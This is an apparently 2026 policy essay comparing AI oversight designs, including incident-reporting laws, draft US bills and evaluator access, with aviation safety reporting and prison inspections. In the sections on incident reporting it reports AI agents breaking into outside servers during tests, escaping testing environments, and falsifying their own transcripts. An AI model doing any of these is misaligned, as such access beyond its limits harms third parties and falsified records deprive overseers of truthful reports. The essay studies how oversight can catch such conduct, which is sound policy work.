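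The department and the US attorney general could read the unredacted report on request. The bill gives legislative committees no such right, so a committee like the British one that wrote to Anthropic would need a subpoena to read it. The bill also exempts the reports from freedom of information requests. However, the department would have to make its inspection rules through the ordinary public process, in which anyone can comment.

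Parts of the evaluator's task may be impossible at present, because the bill counts precautions as adequate when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, and nobody has a settled way to measure either. The developer would also choose and pay its evaluator. The main protection against lenient evaluators is that the department must revoke an evaluator's licence if a model that evaluator approved turns out to be inadequately protected, unless the evaluator had spotted the problem and recommended a suitable fix. The annual auditors need no licence, so the bill does little to stop companies from seeking out lenient ones.

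At $1 million a day, the fines for one continuing violation would total $365 million a year. That is more than a fifth of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as very large, but less than one day's revenue for Google's parent company.

### Anthropic's draft and the power to stop a model

Anthropic's draft AI safety bill would let evaluators take payment from the companies they assess as long as the payment did not depend on the result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department.

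Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that evaluators would need no licence and face no official standards. He cites Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, who expects auditors to compete by offering the least troublesome audit at the lowest price. The department could not set standards later either. Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, so only Congress could tighten the rules. Hashim does think the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and the risks of automated AI research.

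People disagree more sharply about what should happen after an evaluator finds something alarming. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary order a company to stop using or developing a model. This first order could last up to 45 days, during which courts could review it only on constitutional grounds. A longer order would need written findings and would normally be public. Defying either order would carry fines of up to $10 million a day and possible prison sentences.

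Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. The court would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complains that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. This is a little unfair, since the department could not win without proving an imminent danger. Delay is a better objection, because an evaluator could report a danger within three days, but the department would then have to wait for a trial judge to understand the evidence.

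Anthropic understandably wants a judge involved, having lost two models in June to an unexplained government order. The FRONTIER Act tries to prevent arbitrary orders in another way. It would be the only legal route for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and the secretary would have to send Congress a copy of every order within three days. That seems to me the better protection, although 45 days without a model could still badly damage a company if the secretary were wrong.

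After its draft bill leaked, Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the company had shared the text with a few congressional offices that wanted to see its proposals as a bill, and that the text left out some of what Anthropic would like to see in law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

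### Where the bills stand

The FRONTIER Act has sponsors from both parties, and OpenAI supports the independent audits it would require, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. But in September, LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), showed no action after the bill's referral to two House committees on 23 July. Even committee approval might not have helped much, since none of the 11 AI bills that committees had approved had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, members of both parties were preparing a separate AI safety bill that month, and Semafor reported that AI companies and advocacy groups were commenting on its text before the public could read it.

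Anthropic's text was still a discussion draft when it leaked. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, so supporters of compulsory inspection will probably have to start again with a new bill.

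## Incident reports filed confidentially under law

Compulsory inspection of AI developers may have to wait for another Congress, but California and the European Union already require some developers by law to report serious incidents to a government office. New York's rules take effect on 1 January 2027. In each case, the report stays confidential. Aviation has used confidential reports for fifty years, alongside a separate body that investigates accidents and publishes its findings.

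### How aviation divides the work

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low their clearance allowed them to fly. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

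The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, the space agency, has no such power, so in 1976 it began collecting the reports instead. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System works in these steps:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or cabin attendant sends NASA an account of what went wrong, with a name and phone number on a separate strip.
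2. At least two analysts read the account. If the hazard is urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it, without naming the reporter.
3. An analyst may phone the reporter to ask questions.
4. NASA returns the strip with a date stamp as proof of filing and removes anything else that could identify the reporter. It keeps no record of who wrote the account.
5. NASA adds a selection of the accounts to a public database and describes the lessons in a monthly newsletter.

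The reporter also gets limited protection from punishment. If the FAA learns of the mistake some other way, it can still record a violation, but it will not fine the person or suspend their licence if they reported to NASA within ten days. The mistake must have been inadvertent, and the person must have had no other violation in the previous five years. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes those reports on with the names attached.

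NASA has received more than two million reports, recently roughly 100,000 a year, and says it has never revealed the identity of anyone who filed one. Because people choose whether to report, the number of reports can't be used to measure how common a hazard is. A sudden increase may mean that a runway has become more dangerous or that one airline has encouraged its pilots to file reports.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can investigate an accident even if nobody volunteers information. An airline must notify it immediately of an accident, and of some serious incidents such as a fire in flight. Investigators can enter the site, take the wreckage and subpoena records. They let the airline, the manufacturer and the FAA contribute specialists, who know the aircraft best, but exclude lawyers and insurers. The NTSB usually publishes a preliminary report within about a month, then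 opens a public file of evidence, and after a year or two publishes its finding on probable cause. It handles more than 1,000 aviation accidents a year, mostly involving small private aircraft.

Even the NTSB keeps some things private. It publishes transcripts of cockpit recordings but not the audio, and nobody may use its final report as evidence in a suit for damages. The NTSB can recommend changes but can't fine anyone or change a rule. The FAA must answer its recommendations within 90 days but may reject them. After a TWA jumbo jet exploded off New York in 1996, the NTSB urged the FAA to reduce explosive vapour in fuel tanks. The FAA did not require airlines to fit equipment to do this until 2008.

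The separation works because the two bodies' needs conflict. NASA needs candour, and pilots would say less about a near miss if their reports might become public. The NTSB needs the power to compel evidence and publish it, since the people who know most about a crash may have the strongest reasons to keep quiet. The exception for accidents also stops a crew from concealing a crash by reporting it in confidence.

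Evidence that protection increases reporting is fairly good. In 2001 Denmark promised its air traffic controllers confidentiality and immunity, and reports went from about 15 in the previous year to more than 900. But the same law made it an offence not to report, so confidentiality can't explain the whole increase. It is harder to show how many lives reporting saves. Major American passenger airlines and their regional partners went from February 2009 to January 2025 without a crash that killed more than one person. Better aircraft, training and cockpit warning systems also contributed to that record, and nobody has isolated the effect of confidential reports.

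### What the AI rules require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of these:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
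2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The scale is the same as in the FRONTIER Act (more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage), and the cause must be on the law's list, which includes a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human supervision.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour and must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

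The theft of even the most capable model's weights would therefore not require a report unless someone was hurt. The law's whistleblower protections use a broader definition, which also covers weight theft that leads to property damage.

The state's Office of Emergency Services receives the reports through an online portal, which the public can also use to file reports. A report need only contain the date of the incident, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The office may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, but it must first consider the risk to trade secrets and security. The public cannot obtain the reports through a public records request.

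New York's RAISE Act defines a critical safety incident in the same words. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A developer will have 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has happened, or learns enough for a "reasonable belief" that it has, according to the text published by the New York State Senate. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) contrasts this with California, where developers must report only once an incident has definitely taken place.

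That difference could matter a great deal when a developer is slow to investigate. In California, the developer can say that it has not yet discovered an incident. In New York, it would have to report a well-founded suspicion, and the state could later ask when its staff first saw the relevant logs.

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A single death qualifies, as does serious damage far below California's billion-dollar threshold.

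Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. They must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Reports should include the chain of events, the root cause and any related near misses, which is much more than California's short statement. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. Companies may comply with the Act in other ways, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, so Meta must still report incidents but doesn't have to follow the code's timetable.

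| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Begins 1 January 2027 | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| If lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | No separate deadline |
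| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Protection from disclosure | Exempt from public records requests | Probably similar to California's | Officials must protect trade secrets and confidential information |
| What the public sees | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 | Annual report from 2028 | No incident reports or summary required |
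| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

New York's protection from disclosure is the least certain entry. The final act follows California's closely, and New York agencies could in any case withhold trade secrets under the state's ordinary freedom of information law. The penalties come from eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*, which reported them when Hochul signed the first version. The encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* gives 2028 for the first annual report. IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry, points out that only the attorney general can enforce the act. A company harmed by an unreported incident therefore could not sue under it.

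In California, too, only the attorney general can seek a penalty, and only from developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The maximum penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest of these developers. The European fine can be 3%, which gives a company a much stronger financial reason to report when in doubt.

### A break-in during an internal test

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a large developer finds that an AI agent it is testing internally has broken into another company's servers and copied some files. Nobody is hurt and the damage is modest.

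In California, the first three kinds of incident do not apply because there has been no injury or catastrophe, which leaves only deception. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied this part of the definition to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and found every element uncertain. The agents might have deceived OpenAI or just used every available means of solving the task. The test was designed to bring out hacking skills, but not an attack on a real company. The hardest element to satisfy was a materially increased catastrophic risk, since the attack caused limited financial harm and no injuries.

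State officials were firmer. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Sixteen days later METR reported that some of the agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. This is much stronger evidence of deception than the public had at the time of the hearing, though it does not establish how much the incident increased catastrophic risk. The state's position did not visibly change. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

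So California would probably not require a report in this example. If the agent had also hidden its actions from its developer, and the developer accepted that this showed a greater catastrophic risk, the report would be due by 16 March. The public annual report due on 1 January 2028 might then include the incident in its count, without naming the developer.

The state might also learn of the break-in from the summaries that large developers must send to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. These cover any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of the developer's models, and an honest summary might well mention an agent that had escaped from a test. But the summaries are also exempt from public records requests, and SB 53 does not include them among the documents that the office may pass to the legislature or the federal government. Arnold and Llerena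 criticise restrictions of this kind because the federal government would usually have to deal with a serious threat to national security.

In New York the deadline would be 4 March if the developer already had grounds to believe that the incident qualified. The earlier trigger doesn't lower the threshold, because the developer must still reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred, and a break-in without deception or injury isn't one.

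Europe is the most likely of the three to require a report. The code's deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach would be 6 March. If the copied files contained personal data, the incident might also count as a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The duty to report is clearest if the agent ran on a model already on sale in Europe. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so a developer could argue that the Act doesn't cover an incident involving only an unreleased model. However, the code asks signatories to manage risks throughout a model's development. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI model obligations in force* says that the code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents unclear and gives developers some leeway. No rule would require the developer or the AI Office to tell the public about the incident.

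### Does secrecy produce more reports?

A confidential report spares companies the usual worries about attackers and competitors. California's legislature also argued that public disclosure could compromise the response to an incident. The European Commission has tried to reassure companies about legal risk by saying that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

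But confidentiality was only part of why pilots reported incidents. Their reports also went to an agency with no power over them, and reporting protected them from penalties. SB 53 offers a company no such protection, and the attorney general, who enforces the law, can receive its reports. The cautious choice for a company's lawyers may be to read the definition narrowly and file nothing.

The two systems also differ in who reports. A pilot can write to NASA without the airline's permission. SB 53 protects employees who take concerns to the attorney general, but only those whose job is to assess or deal with critical safety incidents, and only if the concern is about a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law. The state's portal accepts reports from anyone, but only about critical safety incidents, so an engineer who notices a minor escape from a test has no equivalent of NASA's form.

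The reporting thresholds are an even bigger problem. Aviation keeps reports of near misses confidential and investigates disasters in public, whereas California requires no report of most near misses and would keep the report of a disaster confidential. Arnold and Llerena point out that the government would learn little new from reports limited to mass casualties or enormous damage. Near misses are useful because others can learn from them before anyone dies. TWA's passengers might have lived if its pilots had heard about United's near miss.

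This also defeats the law's purpose, which *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes as producing evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy. Singer and colleagues think California still has to decide how to sort and prioritise the incident information it receives. The state may not have received much. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's web page *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If the summary lists no incidents, readers won't be able to tell whether none occurred, companies didn't report them or the definition of an incident was too narrow.

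Even a full set of reports would be hard to anonymise. NASA can anonymise a pilot's account by removing the name and airline, because thousands of other flights resemble it. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so an account detailed enough to be useful might immediately identify one of them. The state could protect the company by publishing only totals, but these would lack the detail other developers need to fix a testing environment.

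In the summer of 2026, developers learned about one another's incidents from public disclosures. Anthropic disclosed its incidents nine days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, and Meta publicised one too. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover Anthropic's or Meta's incidents either, or an earlier case in which, according to Reuters, OpenAI agents hijacked a German website in May. The timing doesn't prove that one disclosure led to another, but the public record gave every developer running similar tests a reason to check its own logs, which a confidential report to the state could not have done.

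Publicity cannot fully replace a legal duty to report, since the German case stayed secret until journalists found it. A company may also voluntarily report an incident that the victim has already noticed but keep quiet about one that nobody else knows of. A legal duty is most valuable for incidents of the latter kind, if it covers them.

Victims have the strongest complaint about the present arrangement, because SB 53 does not require a developer to tell a company that the developer's model has broken into its servers. Keeping incident reports from the public is no reason to keep the victim uninformed. A victim that hasn't noticed the intrusion, like two of those Anthropic later contacted, can't change its passwords or warn its customers. Data breach laws are little help, because the victim doesn't know it has anything to report.

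Some delay in telling everyone else is easier to defend. If several companies run the same faulty software, publishing the flaw before they can repair it would help attackers. Arnold and Llerena suggest that a company could file a simple notice while it deals with an incident and send the details later. They also want governments to be able to warn vulnerable companies and, where appropriate, the public. The 2024 paper *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* had already proposed that developers report safety information to others in the industry and civil society as well as to government.

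Confidential reporting can also fail when the authorities receive plenty of reports. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. Within six weeks the NTSB, using the FAA's own data and voluntary safety reports, found that helicopters and airliners had come close to each other there more than 15,000 times since October 2021, and dangerously close 85 times. The FAA had not acted on the pattern. An AI office that receives every report would need people who can recognise such a pattern, and outsiders can't check whether it has them if they see only an annual total.

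OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it a month after disclosing its part in the attack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. The bill's definition of an incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, but it also required the incident to increase the risk of a very large harm, so OpenAI could have made much the same argument.

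On 18 November the governor's office recommended broader incident reporting, mandatory independent oversight and a power to order emergency shutdowns. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The legislature would have to pass a law to broaden the reporting duty.

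## How the cases compare

The table below applies the five questions from the opening section to ten arrangements. The English prison inspectorate has its own row because it publishes reports without asking the government, which the European Committee for the Prevention of Torture (CPT) normally can't do.

| Case | Who grants entry? | What does the outsider see? | Who gets the findings? | Who controls publication? | What follows refusal or inaction? |
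|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red Cross prison visits | Usually the government; a treaty in wars between states | Detainees, in private, and all the premises they use | The detaining authority | The ICRC | Quiet pressure, suspended visits or, rarely, public condemnation |
| CPT visits | A treaty | Any place of detention, with private interviews | The government, then usually the public | The government, unless the CPT votes for a public statement | A public statement |
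| English prison inspections | A statute | The whole prison, usually unannounced | Ministers and the public | The inspectorate | An Urgent Notification, which obliges the minister to publish a plan |
| Human rights campaigns | Usually nobody | Refugees, former prisoners, relatives, satellite images | The public and other governments | The campaigners | More publicity |
| AI scorecards and product audits | Nobody | Products on sale, published documents, survey answers | The public | The auditors | A low grade, or no score at all |
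| METR's four-company pilot | The companies | Internal models, unedited reasoning, questionnaire answers | Each company, then the public | METR, but companies could withhold facts | The company could leave silently |
| Hugging Face investigation | OpenAI | About 1,300 transcripts and nine researchers, but not the main model | OpenAI, then the public | METR, but OpenAI could redact | METR could describe the gaps |
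| METR's assessment of Anthropic's research | Anthropic | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Anthropic, then the public | METR, but Anthropic could redact | METR could disclose important redactions |
| US and British government testing | The developers | Models before release, sometimes with filters off | The developer, the government and sometimes the public | The government | No legal penalty |
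| AI incident reporting laws | Nobody enters | Whatever the developer writes down | A government office | The government, within limits set by law | Fines |

These cases are not a random sample, so they can't prove that one feature of an arrangement causes another, but they differ sharply in the last column. The official prison inspectors all have a next step, set in advance, if a government ignores them. When an AI company refuses, METR can usually tell readers what it did not see, but in the pilot it could not disclose even that a company had left. Government testers also have no fixed response to a refusal.

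### Is confidentiality the price of consent?

For the Red Cross it often is. The ICRC describes working in many places where outside scrutiny, let alone public criticism, is "extremely unwelcome".

METR's three projects in the table also depended on consent, yet all ended in public reports. The British AI Security Institute's July tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models also ended in public reports. Anthropic later withheld one model from the institute but let it test another before release. In a written answer of 3 December (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026), the government said that the institute had strong relationships with frontier developers, including Anthropic. Governments tend to make such statements, but Anthropic clearly had not permanently denied the institute access to its models.

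I think the difference comes from what the host wants. A government that admits the ICRC may want help with the water supply, which it gets whether or not anyone reads the report. An AI company selling shares or arguing with legislators wants to persuade people that its models are safe, and a favourable report that those people aren't allowed to read is of little use for that.

Two METR publications on Anthropic, released 16 days apart, suggest that AI companies still ask for control over what is published in return for access. For the October review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on the company's internal risk report and called their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had a veto but cut nothing. For the November assessment, METR saw much more, and Anthropic removed most of the key evidence, even though its power to cut material was weaker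 than a veto.

So the formal terms are a poor guide to how much the public will learn. If an evaluator has seen little, the company has little to remove from the evaluator's report. Two publications are weak evidence for a general rule, and research speed is probably more commercially sensitive than the subject of the October review. But AI companies seem to require evaluators with deep access to keep evidence confidential, while the ICRC's hosts require it to keep its conclusions confidential as well.

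METR has not obviously lost access because of its criticism. In May 2026 METR wrote that Anthropic's report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. In August Anthropic let METR start a much deeper study of the same subject. This is encouraging, but outsiders mostly hear about evaluators that were invited back. An evaluator that lost access after a harsh report might be bound by contract not to say so, or might keep quiet in the hope of another invitation.

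### Can inspectors with a right of entry publish more?

The CPT's record suggests that confidential inspection and public reporting can be combined. According to *Preventing torture in Europe* (2026), the committee had made 569 visits by 4 November 2026 and published 518 visit reports, a difference of 51. Russia accounts for 23 unpublished reports, and 13 of the visits took place in 2026, probably too recently for most of their reports to have come out. Apart from Russia, very little stays secret permanently, though some governments take years to agree to publication.

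Russia is also the country that left the system, and the CPT points out that, as a result, no independent outside body can now monitor its places of detention. Keeping Russia's reports confidential may have helped delegates continue their visits until 2021, but it did not prevent the withdrawal.

Azerbaijan is a harder test because the findings were so bad. In July 2018 it allowed the CPT to publish six reports at once, and the CPT declared that ill-treatment by the police, corruption and impunity were "systemic and endemic". Azerbaijan still admitted delegates in 2020 and 2022, but refused in June 2024. The CPT had not yet published a report without Azerbaijan's consent, so that publication cannot have caused the refusal, though the threat of a public statement might have contributed. Delegates returned about 15 months after the refusal, and the CPT adopted its report on that visit in March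 2026.

A prison governor in England who dislikes a published report can't keep the inspectors out next time. A treaty protects inspectors' access less well, because a government can withdraw from it, as Russia did. In this respect, an AI company under a national inspection law would be more like the prison governor than like Russia.

But the legal power to demand information from developers does not by itself make that information public. California can require a developer to report a serious incident, but the report is not released to the public. Inspectors with a legal right of entry have one less reason for secrecy, because they need not fear losing access. Legislators still have to decide who may read the inspectors' findings.

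### A small model

A simple calculation helps to show when access is worth keeping findings confidential. Suppose an outsider sees a share of an institution's serious problems, and the institution corrects a share of those. Multiplying the two shares gives the proportion of all serious problems that get corrected. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Design | Share of problems seen | Share of those corrected | Share of all problems corrected |
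|---|---|---|---|
| Public reporting from outside | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| Confidential inspection | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Private report with a credible threat to publish | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Public reporting with a legal right of entry | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 |

The confidential inspector sees four times as much as the outside reporter, who gets twice as large a share of problems corrected. Confidentiality therefore wins by a factor of two. In general, confidential inspection beats public reporting from outside when

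share seen confidentially × share corrected confidentially > share seen from outside × share corrected after publicity.

Dividing both sides by the share seen from outside and the share corrected confidentially gives

share seen confidentially ÷ share seen from outside > share corrected after publicity ÷ share corrected confidentially.

Confidential inspection leads to more fixes than public reporting only if the inspector's advantage in access is larger than the reporter's advantage in getting problems fixed. With these numbers, the two designs tie if the reporter can see 40% of the problems instead of 20%, or if the institution fixes only 15% of the problems it is told about privately.

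Which model works better depends on the kind of problem. Anyone could buy access to the face analysis programs in *Gender Shades*, so a confidential inspector would have had almost no advantage in finding their errors. Public reporting was the better choice if it was even somewhat more effective at getting them fixed. When an AI system escapes during an internal test, outsiders see almost nothing unless the victim notices, so even a rather ineffective confidential inspector may do better than a campaigner.

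The 0.8 applies only to institutions that let the inspector in. If half refuse, the inspector sees an average of 0.4 of the problems across all institutions and gets 0.12 corrected, the same as the outside reporter. The institutions that refuse may also be the worst ones, in which case 0.4 is too high.

In this example, a threat to publish somewhat reduces the inspector's access, because a nervous host shows less. The threat is still worth having as long as the inspector sees more than 0.48 of the problems. At 0.48, the inspector has lost two-fifths of the original access, and the result equals that of plain confidentiality (0.48 × 0.5 = 0.24).

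The best result depends on the assumption that an inspector with a right of entry loses no access by publishing. Staff may still talk less freely or write less down when they expect a public report. If that cut the share seen from 0.8 to 0.4, the advantage over confidential inspection would disappear. So large a loss seems unlikely to me given the experience of the CPT and the English inspectorate, but they can count how often they are let in more easily than how much people decide not to tell them.

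The designs can also be used together. Suppose that the confidential inspector sees everything the outside reporter sees, and that they succeed or fail independently. For the 0.2 of problems that both see, the chance of correction is 1 − (0.4 × 0.7) = 0.72. Only the inspector sees another 0.6, with a 0.3 chance of correcting each. Together they correct 0.2 × 0.72 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.324 of all problems, slightly more than the inspector with a threat to publish. This supports the Red Cross view that confidential and public approaches complement each other, but only if the reporter's work doesn't lead the institution to expel the inspector.

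The model leaves out deterrence, because it counts only problems that already exist. Guards who expect a public report may refrain from beating a prisoner, and a company that expects one may run a test it would otherwise have skipped. Private criticism can also deter people, particularly if it reaches their superiors, but outsiders can add pressure only if they know about the criticism. The model therefore probably understates the value of publication.

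It also does not account for how repeated visits may change inspectors. They may come to like the people they inspect, or to depend on them for the next invitation, and may then notice less or press less hard. Readers of a public report can at least look for signs of this. METR promises to disclose in its assessments any conflicts of interest that it could not mitigate, but these disclosures would not help the public if the assessments were secret.

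Finally, in the model, what people learn has value only if the institution fixes something. But legislators may need evidence to write a law, and customers may want to avoid a product that its maker won't change. If nobody yet knows how to correct a developer's problem, the share corrected is zero under every design, but people outside the company still have good reasons to want to know about it.

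### Where the comparison with prisons fails

Guards can punish prisoners who tell an inspector how they were treated, which is one of the strongest reasons to keep prison inspections confidential. That reason mostly disappears at an AI company, because a model's transcript does not need protection from reprisals, but it still applies to employees who talk to an evaluator. The English inspectorate's practice of publishing findings while protecting sources would suit those employees, although one of nine researchers is harder to disguise than one of several hundred prisoners.

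A model's account of itself is also less dependable than a prisoner's. Anthropic had to withdraw strong claims that it had based on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs, and some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified parts of their transcripts. But an investigator can put a model back into a similar situation many times with small changes, which no doctor can do with an interrogation. These differences support giving investigators deeper access than prison visitors need, with less secrecy about what they find.

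People can also use AI findings to cause harm, which is rarely true of a report on an overcrowded cell. Attackers may target the evaluator as well. METR (2026) reports that in March 2026 attackers stole one of its keys for using public models and spent a substantial amount of its credits. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an entry point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive in either case, but it counted both as near misses and spent more on security.

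That is a good reason for evaluators to keep few copies of company secrets and to read the most sensitive ones on the company's premises. It may also justify delaying publication of the details of a weakness, but it hardly justifies hiding the general conclusion.

Competition makes secrecy more attractive to companies than it should be to prison services. An AI company that reveals how it improves its models may lose its lead, and the leading company has the most to lose, so each would rather the others disclosed first. A rule that applied to all frontier developers at once would help, though the leader would still give away more than it learned. Anthropic already accepts the case for common rules in other matters. In its reply to Byrne, it mentioned a new essay by its chief executive, Amodei, proposing five principles for AI safety legislation, including a speed limit on AI systems that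 improve themselves.

Competition can also make public reporting more effective. A business that learns one supplier's safeguards are worse can buy its AI from another, whereas prisoners can't move to a better-run prison service. To choose a supplier, the business needs results it can compare across companies, but not the training methods that a rival would want. Competition is therefore an argument for publishing comparable safety results and keeping confidential the methods that make models more capable, at least until they are out of date.

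Prison inspectors also have settled standards to apply. When the CPT asks whether a suspect could see a lawyer, or whether the police told a relative about the arrest, most readers will know what a bad answer means. Nobody has comparable standards for the risk that people lose control of an AI system, which is why Cotra wants evaluators to publish their evidence. Even fairly ordinary evidence can be hard to interpret. In its May review, METR thought that Anthropic's survey of how its employees used its models gave little information about the overall level of risk. It objected to the sample size, the framing and how finely the questions distinguished between answers. METR had also found in earlier research that people often misjudge what such surveys ask about.

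METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low, but a reader who had seen only that conclusion could not have known about any of this. While standards remain unsettled, there is therefore a strong case for publishing evidence and methods, even where the evaluator and the company reach the same verdict. The British government also told Parliament that the AI Security Institute would publish details of new international technical standards, for discussion, before the G20 meeting in Miami. If evaluators eventually agree on such standards, readers will learn more from a short public verdict than they do now, and companies will have a better case for keeping some of the underlying evidence private.
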